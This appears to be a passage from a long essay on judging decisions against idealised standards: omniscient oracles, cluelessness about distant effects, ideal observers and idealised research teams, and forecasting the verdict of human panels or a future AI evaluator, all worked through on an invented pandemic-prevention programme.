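The rates of approval differ so much because a pass or a fail records only whether the score is above zero. If an oracle gives one pass and 199 fails, those verdicts leave out that the gain from the pass was 999 times the loss from each fail. Anyone comparing the oracle with an earlier judge should therefore get numerical scores from both, average each judge's scores, and only then convert the averages into verdicts if needed.

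The identity is also useful in practice before any oracle has answered. If the ministers value the programme at +4 but expect a better-informed judge to value it at +6 on average, they have contradicted themselves and should immediately revise one of the two figures.

The averages need not match if the two judges started from different probabilities. Suppose engineers run a test that comes out positive 80% of the time if the programme works and 20% of the time if it does not. The ministers gave the programme an even chance of working. A later judge who started from the same probability would raise it to 80% after a positive result and lower it to 20% after a negative one, and so would score the programme at +7 or +1. The two results are equally likely, so the average is again +4. A more sceptical judge, who saw the same test but had given the programme only a 10% chance of working, would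 score it at about +2.1 after a positive result and −0.7 after a negative one. The ministers should expect this judge's scores to average about +0.7.

The judges must also share values. If the oracle put the harm from the catastrophe at only 100 units, its scores would be +99 and −1, averaging −0.5. Nor may anyone select cases by their outcomes. A newspaper that examines only programmes followed by a catastrophe will find that the oracle scores them all −1, while a prize committee that considers only prevented catastrophes will find that it scores them all +999.

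Even when all these conditions hold, the identity shows only that the ministers' expectations are consistent, not that their probabilities are correct. If programmes of this kind work one time in ten rather than one time in two, the oracle's scores over a large number of them will average zero, whatever the ministers expected.

### Better acts that nobody could find

So far the oracle has compared the programme with doing nothing. It could also compare the programme with everything else the ministers might have done. Eric Wiland argues in *Monkeys, Typewriters, and Objective Consequentialism* (2005) that, whatever a person does, they could almost certainly do something else with even better consequences. If only the best act is right, people almost never act rightly.

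The title alludes to the monkeys who would type out great literature if they had enough time. A minister with a keyboard is physically able to type an explanation of how to cure AIDS. A keyboard with 30 keys allows about 10<sup>2954</sup> different pages of 2,000 characters. If any of them describes a cure, or a cheap way of removing the danger that the programme is meant to reduce, typing that page would have been better than almost anything a government does. The oracle would therefore have to condemn the programme even in the rare cases when it prevents a catastrophe.

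Most people would say that the minister could not have typed out the cure, because the minister didn't know what it was. Howard-Snyder, in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, uses the same thought to argue against objective consequentialism. She can make each of many series of chess moves, at least one of which would beat the grandmaster Anatoly Karpov, but she still can't beat Karpov. In the same way, people can perform the act that would have the best consequences, but they can't produce the best consequences, because they don't know which act it is. If people ought to do only what they can do, a theory that tells them to produce the best consequences must be false.

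Erik Carlson compared the task to opening a safe without knowing its ten-digit combination. In one sense a person can open the safe, because they can dial any ten digits, including the right ones. In a comment on Howard-Snyder's article, Qizilbash (1999) thought that she had not taken seriously enough a version of the theory that applies only to acts people can perform. He believed, however, that other arguments about "ought" and "can" defeat that version too. Howard-Snyder defended her position in *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999) and noted that both critics relied mainly on distinguishing several senses of "ought" and "can".

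Andrić (2016) revisits the exchange and disagrees with both sides. He agrees with Howard-Snyder that an ordinary player can't beat Karpov in any sense that matters morally. But he understands objective consequentialism as an explanation of what makes an act right, not as an instruction to "produce the best consequences". The act it requires of the player is a particular series of moves. She can make each of them, but she doesn't know that they are the ones required.

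Andrić's answer saves the theory from contradiction, but it doesn't make the oracle more useful. An oracle that criticizes ministers for failing to type out a cure will give the same verdict on nearly every decision in history. The remedy is to settle the list of alternatives before asking for a verdict, and to include only options the decision-makers could have identified and carried out on purpose. This rules out typing the cure because the ministers couldn't have identified the text, though they could have typed it if someone had handed it to them. It also rules out the millisecond differences that trouble Hájek, because no amount of information would enable a man to arrive at the pub at exactly the right millisecond.

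### Effects that nobody can trace

Even with two options on the list and a fact about each, people might have no way of telling what the oracle would say. Lenman argued in 2000 that this is nearly always so. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* sets out his argument in steps, which come to this:

1. Acts that affect who will be born have enormous effects that nobody can trace, and so do the acts that lead to them.
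2. Many of the most important acts are of this kind, and so are a great many trivial ones. Their foreseeable effects are a drop in the ocean of their actual effects.
3. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, nobody can tell whether such acts are right.
4. Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust changed who was later born on a vast scale, so on this theory nobody could tell whether it was wrong.
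5. People can tell that it was wrong, so the theory is false.

Someone might resist the first step by arguing that great events depend less on individuals, and that the Holocaust might have happened without Hitler. Another reply appeals to chance. In *Chance and the Dissipation of our Acts' Effects*, Derek Shiller (2021) argues that if chance events are everywhere, an act's effects are likely to dissipate within a short time. The distant future would then look much the same whichever option people chose to an oracle that scores acts by the chances of their possible outcomes, but the problem remains for an oracle that knows exactly what would have happened.

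Greaves accepts that this second oracle is out of reach. She considers the hope, suggested by G. E. Moore and asserted by J. J. C. Smart, that the effects of an act fade with time, like ripples on a pond. She replies that even helping an old lady across the road changes who is later born. Everything those people do counts among the effects, and their number grows with each generation.

We also can't count on the good and bad effects cancelling out. Some will, but the theory of random walks shows that the remainder tends to grow with the number of effects. If an act has *n* independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the typical gap between the total good and the total bad grows with the square root of *n*. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act is objectively better than another.

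Suppose the decision to fund the programme also has 10,000 untraceable effects, each worth one unit for or against. On average they will leave a balance of about 80 units in one direction or the other, far more than the programme costs. The oracle would now approve of the programme in almost 50% of cases instead of 0.5%, although the average score would still be +4. Effects that have nothing to do with a decision's merits can thus make an all-knowing judge a hundred times as likely to approve of it.

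Greaves disagrees with Lenman about what people should do in this position. She points out that they can still compare the expected values of two acts. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might not helping her, and every such story about one act has an equally plausible counterpart about the other. If people give both stories in each pair the same probability, the distant effects add nothing to the difference in expected value, and the foreseeable benefit determines which act has the higher expected value. Hájek quotes Greaves as claiming that nobody can ever have the faintest idea which of two acts has the higher expected value, but she states this worry to reject it for cases like the old lady's.

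Lenman had foreseen the reply and objected that it rests on the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give possibilities equal probabilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. The trouble is that the results depend on how the possibilities are divided. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf of books of unknown colours, the rule gives a one-half chance that it is red when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a one-tenth chance when they are ten colours including red.

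Greaves grants that the rule is false in its general form but thinks Lenman rejects too much. Someone who knows only that a coin is about to land heads or tails should surely give each a probability of one half, and doctors rely on similar assumptions when they draw conclusions from medical trials. She admits that nobody has yet worked out exactly when the rule applies. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) had concluded that the rule has no independent defence but that practical rationality can't do without it. Chappell thinks the burden is on the critic. Someone who saves a child's life has one good reason to do it, and the possibility that the child is an ancestor of a future Hitler is no reason against it unless the critic shows that the risk is greater if the child lives.

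Lenman also held that saving one life is a very weak reason to act compared with such enormous unseen effects. This seems to be a mistake, because a life does not become less valuable when other lives are also at stake, as both Chappell and the MIT notes observe. Cowen, in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, similarly argues that some short-run benefits are large enough to pursue despite great uncertainty about the long run.

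Lenman advised that people should not ordinarily treat invisible consequences as a moral concern. Chappell tests this with a box from the gods. If someone opens it, it will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one, and nobody can tell which. The owner has no reason either to open it or to leave it shut. But a decent owner would be desperate to find out what it does, which would make little sense if the result didn't matter morally. Chappell is more convincing on this point, and the oracle's verdict can matter a great deal even to people who cannot learn it.

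Greaves calls cases like the old lady's simple cluelessness. She is much less confident about complex cluelessness, in which people have some reasons to think that one act will have better distant effects, other reasons to think that it will have worse ones, and no clear way of weighing them. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Evaluators rank it highly because it prevents deaths among children under five. But preventing these deaths also changes the size of the population, because the survivors may have children and parents may have fewer children when more of them survive. These effects could be larger than the benefit to the children. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be harmful and that it would be beneficial, and they are not symmetrical, unlike the stories about the dictator. The fact that the argument is unfinished does not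 justify giving the two sides equal probabilities.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. The problem is also not confined to consequentialists. Greaves remarks that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, and Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, agrees that cluelessness may threaten other theories.

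The invented programme avoids the complex problem only because it never causes harm. A real programme against pandemics might train people to handle dangerous viruses, and some of them might later misuse the skill or have an accident. An oracle would know whether this happened and how much harm it did. But if the evidence available in 2026 does not support any single set of probabilities for these outcomes, the ministers have no figure like +4 that the oracle's scores would match on average.

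## Judging by a large team with centuries to think

Better reasoning can't bring the ministers much closer to the oracle's verdict on their programme, because that verdict depends on whether a catastrophe with a 10% chance would in fact have happened. The ministers could think for years and still know only the 10%. Careful people can hope to approach the judgement of an idealised team, such as 10,000 able researchers who spend 300 years on whether the government should have funded the programme in 2026. The researchers still wouldn't know if the catastrophe was coming, so they would have to weigh the possible outcomes by their probabilities, as the ministers did. But they would have time to check every step, and would soon notice, for example, that Thorstad's asteroid calculation leaves out a factor of 1/6,000.

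Individuals sometimes work out part of what a large team with plenty of time would conclude, as Zhigang Guo did when he estimated Chinese fertility from the 2000 census. Given the same census, such a team would probably have agreed with him long before the 2020 census supported his estimate.

The team also avoids Hájek's doubts about acts that nobody performs, because it estimates only the chances of the possible outcomes. In a case of complex cluelessness, it might still report after 300 years that the evidence does not support any single set of probabilities. That failure would be good evidence that the question itself is hard, whereas ministers who can't settle on a figure may just have run out of time.

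### The programme under this judge

Suppose the programme's success depends on its design, and the team can establish whether the design works. The team then scores the programme at +9 if the design works and −1 if it doesn't, each with a probability of one half, like the judge in the previous section who learned only whether the design works. Even a programme that scores +9 is unlikely to prevent anything, because a working design makes a difference in only 1% of cases.

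The team might also make only partial progress. If it gives the design a probability *p* of working, it scores the programme at 10*p* − 1. This is negative only when *p* is below 10%, so the team could believe that the programme will very probably fail and still approve of it. Ministers who want to predict the team's verdict therefore have to guess whether centuries of study would bring *p* below 10%, not whether the design works.

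### What has to be specified

Two people could agree to accept the verdict of "a large team with centuries to think" but imagine teams that would contradict each other. Whoever sets up the judgement has to choose the team's members, how much time they have, their tools, their information cut-off, their starting values, and rules for combining their views and for stopping.

The team in the table has 10,000 members from many fields, 300 years to work, and the means to analyse and test the design. It uses no records of events after 2026, and it counts the catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units, as the government does. It averages its members' probabilities and reports in year 300, with a score of +9 or −1. Each row of the table changes one of these choices.

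| Item | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Only the programme's designers, who never come to doubt it | +9, even if it doesn't work |
| Time | 10 years, when the analysis takes 50 | +4 |
| Tools | No tests, when reading alone can't settle the matter | +4 |
| Information cut-off | 2126 | −1 if the catastrophe has happened; about +10 if it has not and the design works |
| Starting values | The catastrophe counts as a loss of 50 units | −0.5, even if the design works |
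| Combining views | 4,000 members are certain that it works and 6,000 that it doesn't | +3 by averaging; −1 by majority vote |
| Stopping | Report in year 100, before someone finds a mistake in a favourable analysis | +9 instead of −1 |

The figure is about +10 because a century without a catastrophe is slightly more likely if the programme prevented one. When the design works, 91 centuries in 100 pass safely, one of them because of the programme. Given a safe century, the programme's expected value is then 1,000/91 − 1, or just under +10.

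The choice between averaging and voting matters because the team may still disagree after long deliberation. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had 50 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, analyse the origins of Covid-19. Ten of them ended with a dissenting belief, according to *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*. If a fifth of the idealised team were certain that the programme works and the rest were certain that it doesn't, a vote would give −1 and an average would give +1. Averaging seems better here because a vote ignores how much the government would lose if the minority were right.

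The team's tools can also conflict with the cut-off on its evidence. If the team tests the design in 2150, it learns something that nobody knew in 2026, even without looking at what happened to the programme. Calculations do not conflict with the cut-off, because they only draw out what the evidence of 2026 already implied. A historian who asks what that evidence supported should therefore let the team calculate but not make new measurements. Planners who want to know whether the programme is worth copying should allow both.

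### From the ideal observer to humans consulting HCH

The idea of defining the right answer by an improved judge is older than its use for long-run actions. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means saying that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows and can vividly imagine all the non-moral facts. It is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal person. It knows as much as the oracle, and its reactions also provide a way to value the histories it compares, which the oracle lacked.

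In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton gives each person their own judge. To find out what is good for someone, A, he imagines A+, a version of A with complete and vivid knowledge and no failures of reasoning. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Loeb (1995) explains that such theories became so popular because, when people's desires change as they learn more, the new desires often seem better, and the information seems to be responsible.

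Railton asks what A+ would want A to seek, because what A+ wants for himself may be quite different. A+ already has all the information, so he needs no more, but he may well want A to get some. Similarly, the idealised team should ask what a government with a deadline and the evidence of 2026 should have done. It might answer that the government should have paid for a test first.

A second example of Railton's shows that a well-informed judge may still have to answer with a probability. Someone who knew all the relevant physics might assign a probability of one-fifth to a certain rate of decay in a uranium sample. The laws of physics make one-fifth the right answer, and the expert's opinion only reflects it.

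Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea from one person to humanity in 2004. His "coherent extrapolated volition" is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be. He meant it as a goal for an AI, and *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* stresses that such goals are hard to specify directly. To combine people's views, he proposed that the AI act on their extrapolated wishes where those wishes converge and not where they conflict.

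Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make a definition of this kind precise. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for defining what is good by a procedure for finding out, rather than by a list of good things. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarizes it, the proposal starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment in which that brain will spend centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The right values are then whatever utility function, or numerical scoring of outcomes, the brain arrives at. The summary compares this with the number of primes below 2 to the power 2<sup>100</sup>, which is easy to define and very hard to compute. An AI could still estimate the answer and act on the estimate. *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world more briefly, as how good someone would judge it to be after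 an idealized process of reflection.

Christiano claimed that his formalization was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

In 2016 Christiano described a judge made up of a man called Hugh and many copies of him. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the same machine, so he can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano named this process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Each copy has to break a hard question into easier parts and combine the answers, because if every copy passed the question on unchanged, nobody would do any work.

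Suppose each copy has one day and may ask ten questions, and there are ten levels of copies. The whole tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or roughly three million years, which is as much as 10,000 people do in 300 years. But nobody in the tree thinks for longer than a day. If a question about the programme can be split into parts that someone can finish in a day, the tree and the team might give the same answer. If answering it takes judgement that a person acquires only after years in a field, the tree might never produce the answer. A specification of an idealised team should therefore state how long each member thinks, as well as how much work the team does in total.

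### Can anyone be that well informed?

David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the 1990s that Railton's advisor could not judge which of several lives is best for someone, because that requires knowing what each life is like from the inside. Sobel pointed out in 1994 that some experiences rule out others. For example, someone who has sampled every alternative cannot experience the life of an Amish woman who has never known what the wider society offers. The advisor could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it before the next one and recover all the memories at the end. But Sobel doubted that anyone could recover memories of so many lives at once and still compare them sensibly, and the result might depend on the order.

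Rosati (1995), who calls these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, argued that taking in so much information would change the advisor's personality. A person's traits affect how she judges the lives she learns about, and there is no neutral personality from which to assess them all. Rosati also asked why anyone should defer to a self who had changed so much. Railton had noticed part of this difficulty. He wrote that giving people full information may disturb the interests the exercise is meant to measure, just as asking people about their preferences can change what they say. He thought this was a reason for caution but not for scepticism.

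Sobel's objection applies less to a team than to a single advisor, because a team can divide the work. One member can have lived the sheltered life and another the worldly one, and each can report on it. The team hardly needs such reports for the invented programme, where it only has to compare a loss of 1,000 units with a loss of 1. It would need a great many for China's one-child policy, because it would have to weigh prosperity against forced sterilisation and decide how to count the loss of a child who was never born. Members who had lived different lives might well disagree, and the rule for combining their views would then determine the verdict.

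Rosati's question about deference becomes more pressing over 300 years, because the team's values might by then repel the people who appointed it. One answer is to proceed in small steps. People first imagine themselves rested and better informed, and then let those improved selves decide how to continue. This protects against sudden changes, but even if each step is acceptable to the people who take it, the final result can still be one that the people at the beginning would reject. The organisers could instead accept only conclusions that the team can explain to people with the values of 2026, but they would then lose any moral discovery that takes more than a lifetime to understand.

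### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch made a different objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). People normally prefer judgements made in good conditions because those judgements are more likely to be correct. For example, someone who reads a clock in good light is more likely to see the right time, which does not depend on what anyone sees. But some philosophers believe that things are valuable only because people would want them if they were better informed. These philosophers can't say that better-informed wishes are closer to an independent truth about value, because on their view there is no such truth. Enoch asked why, in that case, they don't make value depend on the wishes people actually have.

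Joe Carlsmith gives them an answer in *On the limits of idealized values*. In his example, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a simple robot without consciousness. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about it in that way. People want to be able to say that Alfred is making a mistake, and they can't if his present wishes settle the matter. This explains why these philosophers want to idealise, but it does not quite show that they are entitled to, because wanting a theory to allow for mistakes is not evidence that it is true.

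Railton replies more directly that the facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make it good for him to drink clear fluids. On this account, Lonnie-Plus's wishes don't make the fluids good for Lonnie. They only reflect those facts, much as the expert's opinion reflects the physics of uranium.

The same is true of the idealised team when it studies whether the programme works. The design works or fails whatever anyone thinks, so people have the ordinary reason to trust a longer investigation. Enoch's question is harder to answer for the team's values, because someone has to explain why the values it holds in year 300 should count for more than the ones it began with. The organisers can avoid the question by fixing the values at the start and letting the team study only the facts. But if they had fixed the values of the Chinese planners of 1980, the team might have kept giving coercion too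 little weight, however much it learned about the effects of coercion.

### Whether the team would ever agree

Firth's definition appeals to the reaction of "any" ideal observer, so it gives no clear guidance if two such observers react differently. Yudkowsky's version likewise gives no instruction where wishes don't converge. These gaps matter because a long deliberation might never end, or might reach a conclusion that depends on its starting point.

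Disagreements about facts tend to shrink as evidence accumulates. The test from the previous section comes out positive 80% of the time if the programme works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Suppose one member of the team initially gives the programme a 50% chance of working and another gives it 10%. After five independent tests, all positive, the first is 99.9% sure that it works and the second is 99.1% sure. A member who started at exactly zero would stay at zero whatever the results, which is a reason to choose members who don't regard the question as closed.

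Nobody knows of a similar test for values. Railton suggests two reasons to hope that values would settle as well. First, there are fairly definite answers about how a person's desires would change after learning one new thing, so perhaps a long series of such changes would lead to A+. He grants that this assumes the order of learning doesn't affect the final result, which he calls "a big 'if'". Second, people who come to believe the same things tend to want the same things, so a complete set of shared beliefs might determine their desires too, though he calls that another big "if".

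Both assumptions could easily fail for the one-child policy. Someone who first spends a year on the testimony of sterilised women may never give much weight to population projections, while someone who starts with the projections may always regard the coercion as a harm to weigh against a benefit. The organisers could allow for this by imagining several teams with different members and reading orders. If all the teams reached the same verdict, it would not matter much which one the organisers had chosen. If one team scored the programme at +9 and another, which cared less about the catastrophe, scored it at −0.5, there would be no single ground truth until someone chose between their values. The teams' work would still have narrowed the dispute to that choice.

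### Predicting the result of a longer study

Nobody can assemble the idealised team, so people who use it as a standard have to predict its verdict. An experiment published in 2019 tested a very small version of that task. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes how forecasters tried to predict what Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in non-fiction books, would conclude after studying a question further.

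1. She chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in western Europe. One was that Britain before the industrial revolution had a legal climate more favourable to industry than the continent did. She rated each claim's importance and spent three minutes on a first estimate of how likely it was to be true.
2. Nineteen forecasters, mostly recruited through the effective altruism movement and forecasting websites, predicted what she would say after about 45 minutes of research on each claim. They also wrote comments giving their sources and reasons.
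3. She researched eight of the claims, chosen at random, for six hours in all. She could read the forecasters' sources and arguments, but the organisers had removed their probabilities and opinions.
4. After reaching her conclusions she saw the full predictions and could change her mind. She never did.
5. She then studied two of the claims for another three hours each and reconsidered the others a week later. Her answers stayed highly consistent.

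Van Nostrand gave her answers as probability ranges, showing where she expected her opinion to be after further research. So the forecasters were predicting a 45-minute judgement that was itself a prediction of a longer one. People trying to anticipate an idealised team would need a similar chain, with each stage estimating the result of a more thorough one.

The organisers measured accuracy with a logarithmic score, on which zero is perfect. The forecasters' average prediction scored about −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to an event that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, equivalent to giving that event only about 5%. The forecasters predicted her considered opinion far better than her own first estimates did. One possible reason is that averaging several predictions produced a wider range, which avoids the heavy penalty for being confident and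 wrong.

Asking all nineteen cost about 20% more per question than asking Van Nostrand herself. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports that each unit of money and time spent on them brought 72% as much information as a unit spent on her. Together these figures imply that they supplied about 86% as much information as her own research did. But most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question, so a smaller group might have done nearly as well for much less.

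The organisers later repeated the exercise with paid workers from an online platform, who also scored about −4. This comparison is weak evidence that the first group had special skill, because the online workers spent less effort and did not know whose opinion they were predicting. According to the footnotes to *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the 95% confidence intervals for the two groups also overlapped for most of the experiment. The organisers called the project an exploration and added the second group only after the first had finished.

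The predictions may also have partly fulfilled themselves, because Van Nostrand read material that the forecasters had collected. If they had all relied on the same misleading source, she might have made the same mistake, and the error would have been scored as a success. The organisers also treated her conclusions as the truth when they calculated the forecasters' value. The experiment therefore measured how well people can predict a careful person's opinion, not how often that opinion was correct.

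Van Nostrand spent about 45 minutes researching each claim, about 15 times as long as her first estimate took. If each of the idealised team's 10,000 members worked 2,000 hours a year for centuries, the team would spend eight billion times as long on the programme as she spent on a claim. The team's question would also be harder to describe than a claim in a history book. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* notes that when the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Federation of American Scientists asked people to forecast the value of proposed research projects, a lack of detail about the planned methods hindered the forecasters.

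One part of the design could still work on a larger scale. The forecasters did not know which of the ten claims Van Nostrand would study, so they had reason to take care over all of them. A real panel could likewise spend several years on each of five decisions drawn at random from a list of 500, while forecasters predicted what it would conclude about each of the 500. This would give people a tested estimate of what the panel would conclude about the other 495 after a few years of study, though not after three centuries.

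## Judging by a future AI

A panel that spends several years on each decision can examine only a few. Ozzie Gooen, who leads the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), has proposed a protocol for having a future AI judge the decisions instead.

1. Today an AI or a person recommends a strategy, and the organisers record it.
2. In ten years, the AI evaluator that people then trust most scores the strategy on a numerical scale. The organisers could instead wait until some AI meets a standard they have set in advance.
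3. Back in the present, forecasting systems predict the score that the strategy will get.

The arrangement resembles the experiment with Van Nostrand, with a future AI in her place. People can use the predictions immediately and see who predicted well once the predictions are scored. Gooen sees this as extending forecasting from questions like next year's GDP to evaluations, such as how much economic benefit a particular project created.

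### What the organisers have to settle

The organisers must first decide whether to appoint the judge on a fixed date or when an AI first passes a capability test. A date is easy to keep to, but nobody knows in 2026 how good the AI of 2036 will be. A capability test guarantees a minimum standard, but the wait could be long and much depends on how the test is worded. Suppose that in mid-2024 the organisers had chosen "the first AI that forecasts as well as professionals". *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of teams of bots against professional forecasters on Metaculus. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

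| Season | Bots' score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the bots only had to avoid a statistically significant defeat, they would have passed at the end of 2024 and then failed twice. If they had to finish ahead, they would not have passed yet. If winning the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament for humans and bots, had counted, they would have passed on 5 September 2026, when an AI won it for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Requiring the same result in several consecutive seasons would be safer. The organisers should also ask whether forecasting is the right skill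 to test, since the judge's job is to evaluate strategies.

Someone also has to decide which AI is "most trusted", and people's trust may depend on what the AI has told them. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger describes asking two commercial AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty slowing AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. His own movement was putting money and energy into such a treaty, and he decided that the systems were not good at this kind of question. He may have been right, but he admitted that he had rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views.

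Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests that people are more willing to support new methods of inquiry while they still expect the results to support their beliefs. That is a reason to decide in 2026 how the judge will be chosen, before anyone knows its verdict. The rule might require approval from several technically competent institutions with different political affiliations. It can't fully protect the choice of judge, because whoever has prevailed by 2036 may have shaped both the institutions and the AI.

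The question and the scale also need to be specified. Gooen has considered asking language models for a project's value in dollars to a particular funder, but thought that this would combine several uncertainties in one number. Comparing projects with one another would separate some of these uncertainties, but would require more elaborate software. A simple ranking would be easiest to score, but wouldn't show how much better one project is than the next. For the invented programme, the organisers could ask for the expected value of funding it minus that of not funding it, with the catastrophe counted as a loss of 1,000 units. If they don't specify this loss, the judge will have to use its own values.

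They must then choose the information cut-off. An AI built in 2036 will probably have learned in training what happened after 2026, and the same kind of leakage can spoil backtests. One possible remedy is a model trained only on old text. A judge in 2036 would also need a good archive to reconstruct what people knew in 2026. It could resemble LongtermWiki, a knowledge base of the organisations, debates and track records in AI safety, which is Gooen's main current project according to Foresight Institute.

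Seeing ten more years of events might barely change the judge's verdict on the programme. If the danger is spread evenly over the century, the chance of a quiet decade is about 98.95% without a working programme and 99.06% with one. Ten quiet years therefore raise the probability that the design works from 50% to only 50.03%. A judge in 2036 will have to learn about the design from tests or better reasoning, because it will have learned almost nothing from the outcomes.

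The organisers should also ask the question many times and in different wordings, because the wording can affect the answer. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) gave five leading language models prompts reworded without changing their meaning, and found that even the best, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were substantially sensitive to the wording. Developers have since replaced those models, but the judge of 2036 may have the same fault. In December 2025 Gooen proposed "opinion fuzzing", systematically sampling an AI's judgement across different models, prompts and simulated perspectives. The organisers would have to fix the wordings, the number of runs and the method of averaging beforehand, or someone could keep asking until they liked the answer.

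Finally, there may be no judge, either because no AI meets the standard or because the organisers have gone out of business. Gooen argued that AI could take over much high-level strategic thinking, and less than eighteen months later, in June 2026, he announced that QURI was moving into maintenance mode. The organisers could extend the deadline, pass the question to a human panel, or score the forecasters by how well they predict one another (reciprocal scoring). They could also cancel the exercise, as prediction markets do when they refund conditional bets whose condition was never met. But then the forecasters would be predicting the score only in futures where a judge appears. If a catastrophe would prevent anyone from building one, those futures are disproportionately the ones that went well, so a judge who used hindsight would see an unrepresentative set of outcomes.

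### Panels of people named in advance

Organisers who want to know who the judge will be can appoint people instead of relying on a future AI. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council was a group of researchers with technical expertise in AI who volunteered to settle questions that forecasters could not otherwise score. Its founders gave the example of a prediction, made in 2000, that by 2020 a computer could play the board game Othello at a superhuman level after learning only from games against itself. The method behind AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go in that way, would very plausibly have worked for Othello too. But if nobody had built the Othello player, the prediction would officially have failed.

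The founders suggested asking whether it would seem more than 95% certain that someone could build such a player with the technology of 2020 and a stated budget. Experts can answer that question without anyone building the player. The government's programme raises a similar difficulty because its value also depends on a counterfactual.

The Council also hoped to settle questions of value. Forecasters could predict how plausible a research programme would seem to a named evaluator in three years, instead of having its success defined by a long list of experimental results. The founders set two conditions. Forecasters should generally find it easier to work out the answer itself than to guess the evaluator's opinions, and people should trust the evaluator's view to track something important. A future AI can meet the first condition almost by default, since nobody in 2026 can study its quirks.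 A named expert's published opinions make the expert's view easier to guess, but they also give people grounds to trust it.

A human panel takes more effort to run than an AI and is harder to sustain over decades. Under the plan for the Council, each member would spend about three hours on every batch of questions, roughly once a quarter, and publicly pledge to take part. That would cover a few dozen questions a year rather than thousands. A panel named in 2026 could report in 2036, but for it to report in 2126, someone would have to choose successors for all its members. The organisers could store one version of an AI and run it again on the same question decades later, if they kept the machinery to run it. It might be sensible to use both, with a human panel rechecking some of the AI's verdicts.

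### The verdict on the programme

Suppose the AI judge of 2036 starts from the ministers' even odds and is right 80% of the time about whether the programme's design works. Its judgement is then as informative as the engineers' test described earlier, so it also scores the programme at +7 or +1. Both scores favour the programme, even though the judge gives +1 when it thinks the design probably doesn't work.

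In general, a judge that is right with probability *a* gives 10*a* − 1 after a favourable finding and 9 − 10*a* after an unfavourable one.

| How often the judge is right | Score if it finds that the design works | Score if it finds that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +4 | +4 |
| 80% | +7 | +1 |
| 90% | +8 | 0 |
| 95% | +8.5 | −0.5 |
| 100% | +9 | −1 |

Only a judge that is right more than 90% of the time could conclude that funding the programme was a mistake. The threshold is so high because the programme costs little compared with what it might prevent. If it cost 3 units instead of 1, the judge with 80% accuracy would score it at +5 or −1, and so could conclude that funding it was a mistake.

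The two scores in every row average +4, so forecasters who know no more than the ministers should predict +4 on average, no matter how capable they expect the judge to be. The judge's expected ability affects only how widely they should spread their predictions.

The judge's ability matters more to a forecaster who knows something the judge will miss. Suppose she has studied the design and thinks it 70% likely to work, which makes the programme worth 10 × 0.7 − 1 = +6. If the judge will be right every time, she should also predict an average score of +6. If the judge will be right 80% of the time, she should expect a favourable finding with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. A favourable finding gives a score of +7 and an unfavourable one gives +1, so she should predict an average of 0.62 × 7 + 0.38 × 1, or about +4.7. An accurate forecast of a mediocre judge's score therefore leaves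 out much of what she knows. The organisers could also ask for her own estimate, although the judge's score would be a poor test of it.

### What current AI can do

Finding out what happened is the simplest part of a judge's work, and AI already does it fairly well. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents with web access to write 1,499 questions about events in the last months of 2025, such as whether a regulator would approve a certain drug. In January 2026, three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. They disagreed on 131 questions, which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 helped settle.

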